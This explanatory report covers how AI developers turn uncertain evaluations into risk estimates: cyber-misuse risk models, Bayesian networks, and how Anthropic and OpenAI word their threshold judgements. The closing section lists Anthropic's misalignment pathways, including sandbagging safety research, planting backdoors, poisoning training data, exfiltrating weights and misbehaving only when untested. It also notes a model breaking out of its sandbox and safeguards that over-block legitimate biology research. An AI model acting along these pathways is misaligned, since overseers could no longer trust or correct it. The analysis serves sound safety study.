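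If Greenblatt is right about the companies, an honest figure for confidence in a frontier safety case will often be closer to 60 per cent than to 99. The chance of danger if the argument fails then becomes the more important number. At 99 per cent confidence, raising that chance from 5 to 60 per cent increases the overall chance of being above the threshold only from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent, with the other figures as before. At 60 per cent confidence, the same change increases the overall chance from 2.6 to 24.6 per cent. A company with only moderate confidence in its argument should therefore publish its estimate of the chance of danger if the argument fails, along with its reasons. If a company claims 99 per cent, outside reviewers should closely examine the lowest-level claims in the argument, because a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to overstate its confidence in them.

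## How do quantitative risk models carry doubt from test scores to harm?

A developer doesn't have to decide whether a model is above a capability threshold before it estimates the risk. It can estimate the harm directly and put a range around the estimate. SaferAI, a research organisation, published a method for doing this in December 2025 and applied it to cyberattacks, using the formula:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

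Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the expected harm would rise about fivefold, to roughly $101 million. Someone who looked at only one factor would see a moderate change. Murray and colleagues likewise warn in their method paper that a capability that seems tolerable alone may not be tolerable in combination with others.

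They also note that a risk model's estimates can serve as evidence in a safety case, even though the model follows events rather than the steps of an argument.

### Choosing the attacks and estimating harm without AI

The first step is to choose which attacks to model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by attacker, target and method. It favours common attacks and drops combinations that are unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to become much worse with AI. This leaves nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit stealing missile designs. The paper measures only economic harm, in US dollars.

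In the second step, the study breaks each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, such as gaining access to a network or moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every stage in the scenario succeeds. Murray and colleagues chose not to draw a detailed attack tree for a typical network, because networks vary, data on specific ones is sparse, and experts would have had to supply too many probabilities.

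The third step is to estimate a baseline, the harm that would occur without AI. The researchers used crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each scenario. The data is poor even for this baseline, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations.

### Linking a test score to an attack

The fourth step is to choose tests that could indicate how much AI helps. The researchers considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model has to find, exploit or fix. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had language models rank its tasks in four ways and then merged the rankings.

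The risk model scores an AI system by the hardest task it can complete. The phishing scenario also relies on both benchmarks, although neither tests the ability to deceive people. The researchers assume that skill at the benchmark tasks gives some indication of skill at the rest of an attack.

In the fifth step, experts estimate what each risk factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. With ten risk factors and five tasks per benchmark, a single scenario needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

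The human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, much as Barrett and colleagues did with their simulated panel. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

### Joining the factors and sampling

The sixth step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and arrows run from it to the quantities whose probabilities depend on it. This network starts with the benchmark scores, and arrows run from them to the stages of the attack, the number of attackers and the other factors, which together determine the yearly harm.

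A computer then samples the network many times. Each time, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the harm. The results form a spread. Drawing all the values from one expert preserves the links between that expert's answers. For example, an expert who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage, and mixing answers from different experts would hide that link.

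Users of the network can also express doubt about the test score by entering several possible scores with a probability for each. The published results instead treat each score as known, so they don't account for the elicitation gap.

Including doubt about test scores could greatly change the estimate of harm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that testing showed everything an AI model could do, in which case harm would be 1.5 times the baseline, and a 30 per cent chance that the model could solve much harder tasks, in which case harm would be six times the baseline. The expected harm is 2.85 times the baseline (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 6). If the developer entered only the measured score, it would report 1.5 times the baseline.

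### What the cyber study found

The study compared the baseline with the best AI performance available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. With the October 2025 level of AI, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing. With the hypothetical system, it was higher still. The seven-of-nine result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers left out attacks where they expected AI to make little difference.

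Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached part of the hypothetical level, scoring about 100 per cent on Cybench. A user can enter a new score without interviewing the experts again, but once a model can solve the hardest task, the network can't distinguish it from a better one.

No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, and one reason the simulated experts gave for this was the greater risk of attracting the police. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so research that settled only one would leave much of it in place.

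For ransomware attacks on small firms, the human and simulated experts can be compared:

| | Human experts | Claude playing experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | Fairly consistent with one another | Within 6% of the humans on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as number of attackers | Varied widely, more so for harder tasks | Up to 70% lower than the humans |
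| Increase in total harm | Much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten | Smaller |
| Uncertainty as AI improves | Extreme outcomes become more prominent | No clear pattern |
| Effect of solving a harder task | Harm always rises | Harm sometimes falls |

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated experts may underestimate total risk throughout. If so, the results for the eight scenarios that no human panel assessed are too low.

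### When a narrower range lowers the risk

The best AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce expected harm in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, and partly because of how the experts expressed their uncertainty.

The study uses this formula for the average of a quantity with no natural upper limit:

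average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 100, with a range from 20 to 1,000. The average is 237, because the high end of the range pulls it up. A simulated expert then estimates that AI would raise the most likely number to 120, but gives a range of only 80 to 200. The new average is 127, so the calculation shows AI reducing the number of attackers by almost half, even though the estimate of the most likely number went up.

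Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. An apparent fall in risk can therefore come partly from a change in how the uncertainty was written down.

### What an expected-harm figure hides

The human experts' results are skewed in the same way. Their average estimate of total harm was higher than at least three-quarters of the sampled values because a minority of very bad cases raised it. Someone who saw only the average would not know this, or how much the experts disagreed.

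The spread covers possible values of the *expected* yearly harm, not the range of losses that might occur in a particular year. If everyone agreed that there was a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack costing $100 billion, and no chance of any other loss, the expected harm would be $1 billion, with no spread. But the actual loss in any year would be either zero or $100 billion.

Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. They also think experts find extreme events hard to judge, and suggest modelling these events separately. For damage per attack in particular, a rare catastrophe could account for much of the expected harm.

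The figure also depends on what the model leaves out. The cyber study assumes that defenders don't respond with new defences and that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities. To account for safeguards, the model would need another factor, the chance that an attacker gets past them.

### An uplift model with safeguards

The example safety case for safeguards against misuse includes a simpler model that does account for safeguards. Its inputs include the effort needed to evade them and estimates of how many people attempt an attack, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed with a given amount of effort. It outputs the risk that the AI assistant adds with the safeguards in place.

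Here is an example of such a model with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack. Without AI, 0.1 per cent succeed, which is one success a year. With an unprotected AI system, 1 per cent succeed, so the system adds nine successes. Safeguards then make the system so tedious to misuse that 800 of the 1,000 give up on it and carry on without AI, which leads to 0.8 successes. The other 200 still succeed 1 per cent of the time, which adds two more. The total is 2.8 successes a year, 1.8 more than without AI.

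If only half of them gave up on the system, it would add 4.5 successes instead. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how long would-be attackers persist, and there is little data to base it on. The example safety case urges caution about such sensitive details. A developer could also sample the inputs from ranges, as the cyber study does.

### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

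In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested using Bayesian networks to improve the thresholds themselves. Their paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticises developers for treating cyber thresholds as strict yes-or-no limits and for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few thresholds have used numbers instead. Magic, an AI developer, sets one limit at a tenfold reduction in what an expert attacker would have to spend. OpenAI's 2023 policy suggested a limit based on doubling the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but a later version dropped it.

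The Berkeley proposal makes the threshold a node in the network. The node could have four states, such as low, medium, high and intolerable risk, and the network would give a probability for each. A developer could then report, for example, a 15 per cent chance of intolerable risk instead of a yes or no.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with phishing. They want to predict whether an employee opens a malicious email. The variables include the AI system's command of language, the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, the quality of email filters and how quickly defenders adapt. A more fluent system can write more convincing messages, which raises the chance of success unless the defences improve as well.

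Their network is only a sketch, but some of the evidence they cite can show how it would work. In one experiment, people clicked on links in 54 per cent of messages that an automated AI system had researched and written, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Suppose that 30 per cent of phishing messages are of the AI kind and that filters miss 10 per cent of both kinds. The chance that a message leads to a click is then:

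0.1 × (0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent

If new evidence shows that 80 per cent of messages are the AI kind, the chance rises to 4.6 per cent. If filters then improve to miss only 5 per cent, the chance falls to 2.3 per cent.

Analysts can also use the network to reason from outcomes back to causes. Under the original assumptions, a security team that learns an employee has clicked on a phishing link should raise its estimate of the probability that AI wrote the message from 30 to 66 per cent. Jackson and colleagues propose using this kind of reasoning to find which combinations of events could lead to intolerable risk.

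### Shared causes

A Bayesian network is also useful when several doubts have the same cause. The developer whose model failed its proxy tasks was 20 per cent sure that the elicitation had fallen short and 30 per cent sure that the proxies were invalid. Imagine that both problems are more likely if the testers were rushed:

```
            Testing rushed?
             ↙           ↘
  Full elicitation?    Proxies valid?
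             ↘           ↙
       Model over the threshold?
```

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the testing was rushed. If it was, there is a 60 per cent chance that elicitation fell short and a 70 per cent chance that the proxies are invalid. If it wasn't, these chances are 10 and 20 per cent. The overall chances of the two problems are still 20 and 30 per cent, but the chance of both is now 10 per cent instead of 6. This raises the chance that the model is over the threshold from 9.9 to 11.2 per cent.

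The developer can then enter whatever it learns, at any point in the network:

| What the developer learns | Testing was rushed | Elicitation fell short | Model is over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| The proxies are invalid | 47% | 33% | 27% |
| The testing wasn't rushed | 0% | 10% | 6% |
| The model is over the threshold | 57% | 71% | 100% |

In the second row, a discovery about the proxies makes the developer less confident in the elicitation because it suggests that the testers were rushed. If the developer already knew whether the testers had been rushed, the discovery would not change its confidence in the elicitation.

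A tree can represent all of this, but written out in full it would need 15 probabilities, many of them repeated, where the network needs nine. To find the last row, the developer would have to pick out every path on which the model is over the threshold and recalculate the proportions. A diagram of the network also shows the shared cause directly, whereas someone reading the tree would have to infer it from the numbers. But the network diagram doesn't show the individual sequences of events or the probabilities behind the arrows.

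The cyber study's network has only some of these advantages. The benchmark score acts as a shared cause, since a more capable AI system could help with several stages of an attack. But Murray and colleagues designed the network to estimate the overall chance of a successful attack, and they made the links between stages simple enough for experts to estimate, so it can't always be used to work out how success at one stage affects the chance of success at another.

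### Are the results just guesses?

The main objection to these models is that careful calculation can't make up for guesswork in the inputs. No data set shows how solving a particular Cybench task changes the number of ransomware gangs. Jackson and colleagues also say that nobody has a standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

Murray and colleagues agree that the link is subjective, but argue that the alternatives are limited. Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they are expensive, and no one could run a realistic one with state spies. Researchers can also only test existing AI systems this way. The nuclear industry relies on expert judgement too, and a structured procedure with several experts can reduce individual bias.

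The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring because the experts disagreed about reactor shutdowns. The cyber study also had some problems despite its structured procedure. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

The study also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as might be sensible if they knew that others disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some experts' ranges may therefore be poor guides to their uncertainty, and the sampling carries those ranges directly into the final result.

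Another argument for using numbers is that they make mistakes easier to find. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, researchers can look for the error. But cybercrime losses vary greatly from year to year, and better defences could hide an increase in attackers' abilities. The cyber study also cautions against treating its results as forecasts, which makes this test difficult to apply.

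Numerical estimates help show where experts disagree. In the comparison of human and simulated experts, the two groups mostly agreed about the chances of success but disagreed about quantities, such as the number of attackers. A verbal judgement of "significant uplift" would have hidden this. The disagreement also gives researchers a reason to collect better data on those quantities before relying on simulated experts.

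Jackson and colleagues describe a way to gradually replace guesswork with data. An expert's estimate can be treated as a set of imaginary cases, whose number depends on the expert's confidence. For example, an estimate that 30 per cent of attacks succeed might count as ten cases with three successes. If researchers then record 40 real attacks, of which 20 succeed, the combined estimate is 46 per cent (23 out of 50), based mostly on real cases. This works only if the records are representative, and cybercrime records often leave out failed attacks.

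They also suggest giving a network the information available before a known AI-assisted attack and checking whether it predicts what happened. This would be a better test than asking experts whether the network looks right, but a few famous incidents could not show whether its probabilities are accurate.

Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Even comparisons require care, because comparing averages would have suggested that AI made state espionage less dangerous, when part of the apparent fall came from the simulated experts' narrower ranges.

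## What do developers publish when they cannot rule a threshold out?

Decision trees, confidence scores and risk models all produce numbers, but developers seldom publish one when they announce a new model. They usually write that they "cannot rule out" that the model is over a threshold, that they are treating it as over the threshold "as a precaution", or that they judge it is below the threshold "with some uncertainty". Readers have to guess what probability the company has in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough of these statements since May 2025 for us to compare them with what each company knew and did.

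### Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic's policy matched capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until that May the company had released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 added protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 if a model reached the matching threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it.

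Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Claude Opus 4, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company prepared them anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Opus 4 did better on the evaluations, and Anthropic later wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

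When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it did not yet know whether the model needed ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", though the company was not claiming to know it was risky. Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop anyone stealing the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's computers, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights.

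Kaplan's "close enough" suggests a probability of more than 1 or 2 per cent that Opus 4 was over the threshold. If Anthropic had been almost sure that it was, the company would presumably have said so. Any probability between about 2 and 90 per cent is consistent with what Anthropic published.

### Why "cannot rule out" fits both 2 and 60 per cent

If a developer rules a capability out only when it puts the probability below 1 per cent, "cannot rule out" covers everything above that.

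One hypothetical developer has a model that failed every proxy task. It is 90 per cent sure that its tests were sound. It estimates a 1 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold if the tests were sound, and an 11 per cent chance if they weren't. A second hypothetical developer has a model that passed most of its proxy tasks. It is 60 per cent sure that the tasks fairly represent the real activity. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold if they do, and a 30 per cent chance if they don't.

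- First developer: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02
- Second developer: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60

Both can truthfully say that they cannot rule the capability out.

Developers also choose the limit, and they don't usually publish it. A third company with the same evidence as the first, but a limit of 5 per cent, could announce that its model was below the threshold. Two companies could therefore publish opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models.

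When a developer says it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the reason may be a capable model or poor testing. A developer that had run no tests could not rule it out either. A reader who sees the statement for the first time in a company's reports can't tell whether the model or the testing has changed.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two main capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, but said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2025) that, despite the doubt, releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included training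 the model to refuse suspicious requests and flagging others for experts to review.

According to ailabwatch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the model performed much like earlier ones such as o3. If so, the new designation probably reflected OpenAI's growing caution more than a jump in ability. OpenAI repeated the sentence almost word for word for GPT-5, its next major model.

"No definitive evidence" is even vaguer than "cannot rule out". A company could use it if it were 95 per cent sure that its model crossed the threshold but lacked proof, or if it thought the danger was negligible. We know that OpenAI took the possibility seriously only because it added the safeguards.

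In cybersecurity, High covers models that can write working attacks on well-defended systems using unreported flaws (zero-days), or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" this level. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. A company that assumes every new model might be High doesn't need an estimate for any particular model and doesn't give readers one.

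A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold by finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of promising test results and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring Astra's written reasoning wherever the model was acting as an agent.

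OpenAI changed its wording on 18 August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently discovered flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In work led by experts, it also took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

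This is much stronger evidence than a score close to a limit, because one real success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems and OpenAI described only a few. Even so, "we now believe" suggests a probability well above 50 per cent, and likely above 90.

OpenAI's precaution of 7 August looks justified, since the company reached a firm conclusion 25 days later. But readers of the first announcement could not tell whether OpenAI thought Critical was a remote possibility or the most likely result.

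### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Since February 2026, Anthropic has used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, the threshold quoted at the start, concerns significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage.

According to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In June, Anthropic said it would "treat" the model's successor, Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities, and judged that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 judgment "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. In July, it reached the same conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2 for Claude Opus 5.

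In September, Anthropic went slightly further on CB-1, judging that Mythos 5.1 "has" CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and released the public version, Fable 5.1, without loosening the biological safeguards.

Anthropic therefore handles doubt about CB-2 in the opposite way from its doubt about Opus 4. In 2025, a model needed the stronger safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that it was far enough below the threshold. In 2026, Anthropic is unsure whether the model has crossed CB-2 but proceeds as though it has not. hugobowne, in *Section 2*, summarises the new policy as putting less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall risk. That is defensible if the existing safeguards would also hold back someone trying to build a novel weapon. But it makes the missing probability more important, because a 40 per cent chance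 that the model has crossed CB-2 would be much harder to accept than a 5 per cent chance.

The newest case is Mythos 5.2, from November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic again found that the model had not crossed CB-2, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence. People worked with the model on two research scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria:

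- Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.
- No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how novel its ideas were, and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

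The first two results suggest a large saving in time, though the first is only what the participants believed. The other two suggest that the model still lacks an expert's judgement. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold, but asks what result would have put it above. The question is reasonable because, without a stated answer, Anthropic could explain away a higher score next time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that the model suspected it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

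The table below gives a rough probability range for each wording. Neither company published these ranges, which assume that "ruled out" means a probability below 1 per cent and that a company would say so if it were nearly certain that a model had crossed the threshold.

| Model and threshold | Wording | Probabilities that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, ASL-3 (May 2025) | "can't rule it out", but "close enough" | 2 to 90% |
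| ChatGPT Agent, High in biology (July 2025) | no "definitive evidence", treated as High | 1 to 95% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber (February 2026) | treated as High, as a precaution | 1 to 95% |
| Mythos 5, CB-2 (June 2026) | not crossed, but "much less clear" | 1 to 50% |
| Astra, Critical in cyber (7 August 2026) | "cannot rule out" | 1 to 90% |
| Astra, Critical in cyber (1 September 2026) | "now believe" it meets the threshold | above 50%, probably above 90% |
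| Mythos 5.1, CB-2 (September 2026) | falls short, "with some uncertainty" | 1 to 50% |

### Is precaution the right response?

The main argument for precaution is that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model could lead to many deaths, while adding them to a harmless one wastes some money and annoys some customers. A developer should therefore add safeguards even when the danger is unlikely, as long as the probability is high enough for the expected harm to outweigh the expense and annoyance.

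Anthropic's second reason for applying ASL-3 early to Opus 4 was that it could develop and test the safeguards before it needed them. This reason is somewhat persuasive whatever the probability that the model had crossed the threshold, because a company that waits for proof has to build its safeguards when the danger is already present.

The first argument depends on what the safeguards cost. With the losses in the invented decision tree, the safeguards are worth up to 54 if the probability that the model crosses the threshold is 60 per cent, but only 1.8 if it is 2 per cent. Outsiders who are told only that a developer "cannot rule out" the threshold therefore can't judge whether an expensive precaution was worthwhile.

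The new safeguards for Opus 4 seem to have had few drawbacks. Anthropic aimed them at long, detailed help with weapons rather than single facts, and expected only a moderate increase in computing costs and occasional blocks on legitimate questions. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a much broader set of safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Thezvi estimated that those for biology, cybersecurity and AI development interrupted about 5 per cent of ordinary requests. He still thought this was acceptable, because without the safeguards users could not have had such a strong model at all.

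Some of the blocked work is valuable. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent, while still barring riskier areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, though Help Net Security notes that it still blocks most biology research. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks added no protection, and precaution now gets in the way of less useful research.

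In cybersecurity, needless safeguards can also increase the danger. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive work, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced abilities. While defenders wait for access, attackers can exploit the flaws those defenders would have found. A developer that considers only the burden on itself will underestimate the harm its precautions do to others.

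Precautions also tend to become permanent. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But a developer that already has safeguards in place has little reason to test further unless it would consider removing them. It also keeps releasing stronger models, and the threshold is harder to rule out for each one. By the time Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, it hardly mattered whether Opus 4 had. The temporary safeguards turned out to be necessary for later models, but nobody outside the company could tell how likely it was that Opus 4 had needed them.

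Adding the safeguards first and investigating afterwards is still usually sensible, because a catastrophe would be much worse than blocked questions. But the developer should also publish a probability that the model crosses the threshold, even if it is a range as wide as 10 to 40 per cent, and a date by which it will revisit the decision.

### Rewriting the threshold

A developer's uncertainty about a model can also change because the developer rewrites the threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers develop novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic had made this change by August 2026, and had also changed its threshold for automated AI research. It acknowledged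 that its models may significantly uplift the relevant attackers, but found that they did not meet the new definition.

Under the old wording, that acknowledgement would have been hard to reconcile with a finding that CB-2 was not met, unless, for example, the uplift was for known weapons only. The two are compatible under the new wording, because a model can help an expert a great deal without being able to replace her.

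Thezvi criticises this practice in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks their decisions so far have mostly been good. But the original idea was to agree in advance what a company would do if a model reached a certain point, and he argues that a company that rewrites the condition as its models get close has not really committed itself. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants much stronger reasons for it, especially when a decision is pending. On the new CB-2, he thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to a novel weapon.

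Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both new thresholds in its introduction, under changes to the policy. In its report on Mythos 5.1, the company says it chose the new focus because rare expert talent is "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". If that's true, the most dangerous model is one that can replace an expert a group could never have recruited. A model that only makes existing experts faster is less worrying, because there are few of them and most don't want to build weapons.

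The new wording may also be easier to test. Researchers could check whether a team with the model but no specialist does as well as a team with a specialist but no model. No similar experiment could settle what "significantly help" means. But "functionally substitute" is also a higher threshold, and Anthropic adopted it within about two months of calling its judgement on the old one "much less clear". The timing makes it reasonable to suspect, though it doesn't show, that the company changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. OpenAI, by contrast, used the same definition of Critical on 7 August and on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra met it.

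A developer with good reasons to change a threshold's wording could publish the probability that its next model crosses the threshold under both the old and new wordings, so readers could see how much the rewording changed the estimate.

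## How does Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divide its risk into terms?

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also has a chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic wrote this risk as a sum of terms, each the product of three factors, and gave nearly every factor a level such as "low". This is close to a weighted-branch summary, but with words instead of weights.

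The chapter deals with models that misuse their access inside an organisation in ways that make serious harm more likely later, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

### From total harm to nine factors

Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Honest mistakes don't count. The total risk is the catastrophic harm to expect from all such computations, after allowing for whatever Anthropic does to prevent it. This total has three parts:

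- harm from misalignment that arises naturally in training and acts through one of eight listed pathways;
- harm from misalignment that arises naturally but acts through some other pathway;
- harm from misalignment that a person or another AI model engineered on purpose.

In two of the eight pathways, the model undermines safety research, either by holding back effort in general or by targeting particular projects. In two more, it helps future misaligned models by planting backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. Another two are copying its own weights to outside computers and continuing to run inside the company without supervision. In the last two, it undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

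Anthropic then divides the first part by the kind of misalignment. "Known" misalignment is any kind that the company has reason to think exists. The unknown kinds are "pervasive" if they would affect a broad range of inputs, and so should show up in training or testing, and "context-dependent" if they appear so rarely that testers could plausibly miss them. Anthropic considers only severe cases of the unknown kinds, meaning those that could contribute to one of the pathways. In simplified notation:

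```
R        = R_listed + R_unlisted + R_engineered

R_listed = P_k × H_k × U_k     (known)
         + P_p × H_p × U_p     (unknown, pervasive)
         + P_c × H_c × U_c     (unknown, context-dependent)
```

R is expected harm. P is the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent.

Thezvi calls these equations accounting identities. They are true by definition, but he doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in them.

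Unlike "tests sound" and "tests misleading", the three kinds of misalignment can occur together. A model could have both a known fault and a hidden one, so the three probabilities don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Anthropic can still add the expected harms together, as long as it counts each misaligned computation in only one term.

### The words attached to the factors

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm if it exists (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
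|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No level given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm together (Claim 4) | Included in the level for probability | Low (Claim 5) |

The numbered claims are the steps of Anthropic's argument. For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen came from models trying to complete their tasks, and that none of it was catastrophic. It bases Claim 3 on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. It makes similar arguments for Claim 4, but with less confidence, because rare misbehaviour is easier to miss. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe,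 and that current models are not capable enough.

According to Claim 5, a model would usually need several attempts to do serious damage, and Anthropic would probably notice one of them and step in. In Claim 6, which is weaker, Anthropic says only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about.

Thezvi accepts most of the levels for known and for pervasive misalignment but questions the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Such misalignment could be at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind, because it would appear when the model had the most opportunity to do harm.

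### What is "low" times "low"?

Words like "low" and "high" can be ranked, but there is no rule for whether low times low is very low, or for how many lows add up to a medium. The factors are also on different scales, because a probability is a number between 0 and 1, while harm needs a unit such as deaths or dollars.

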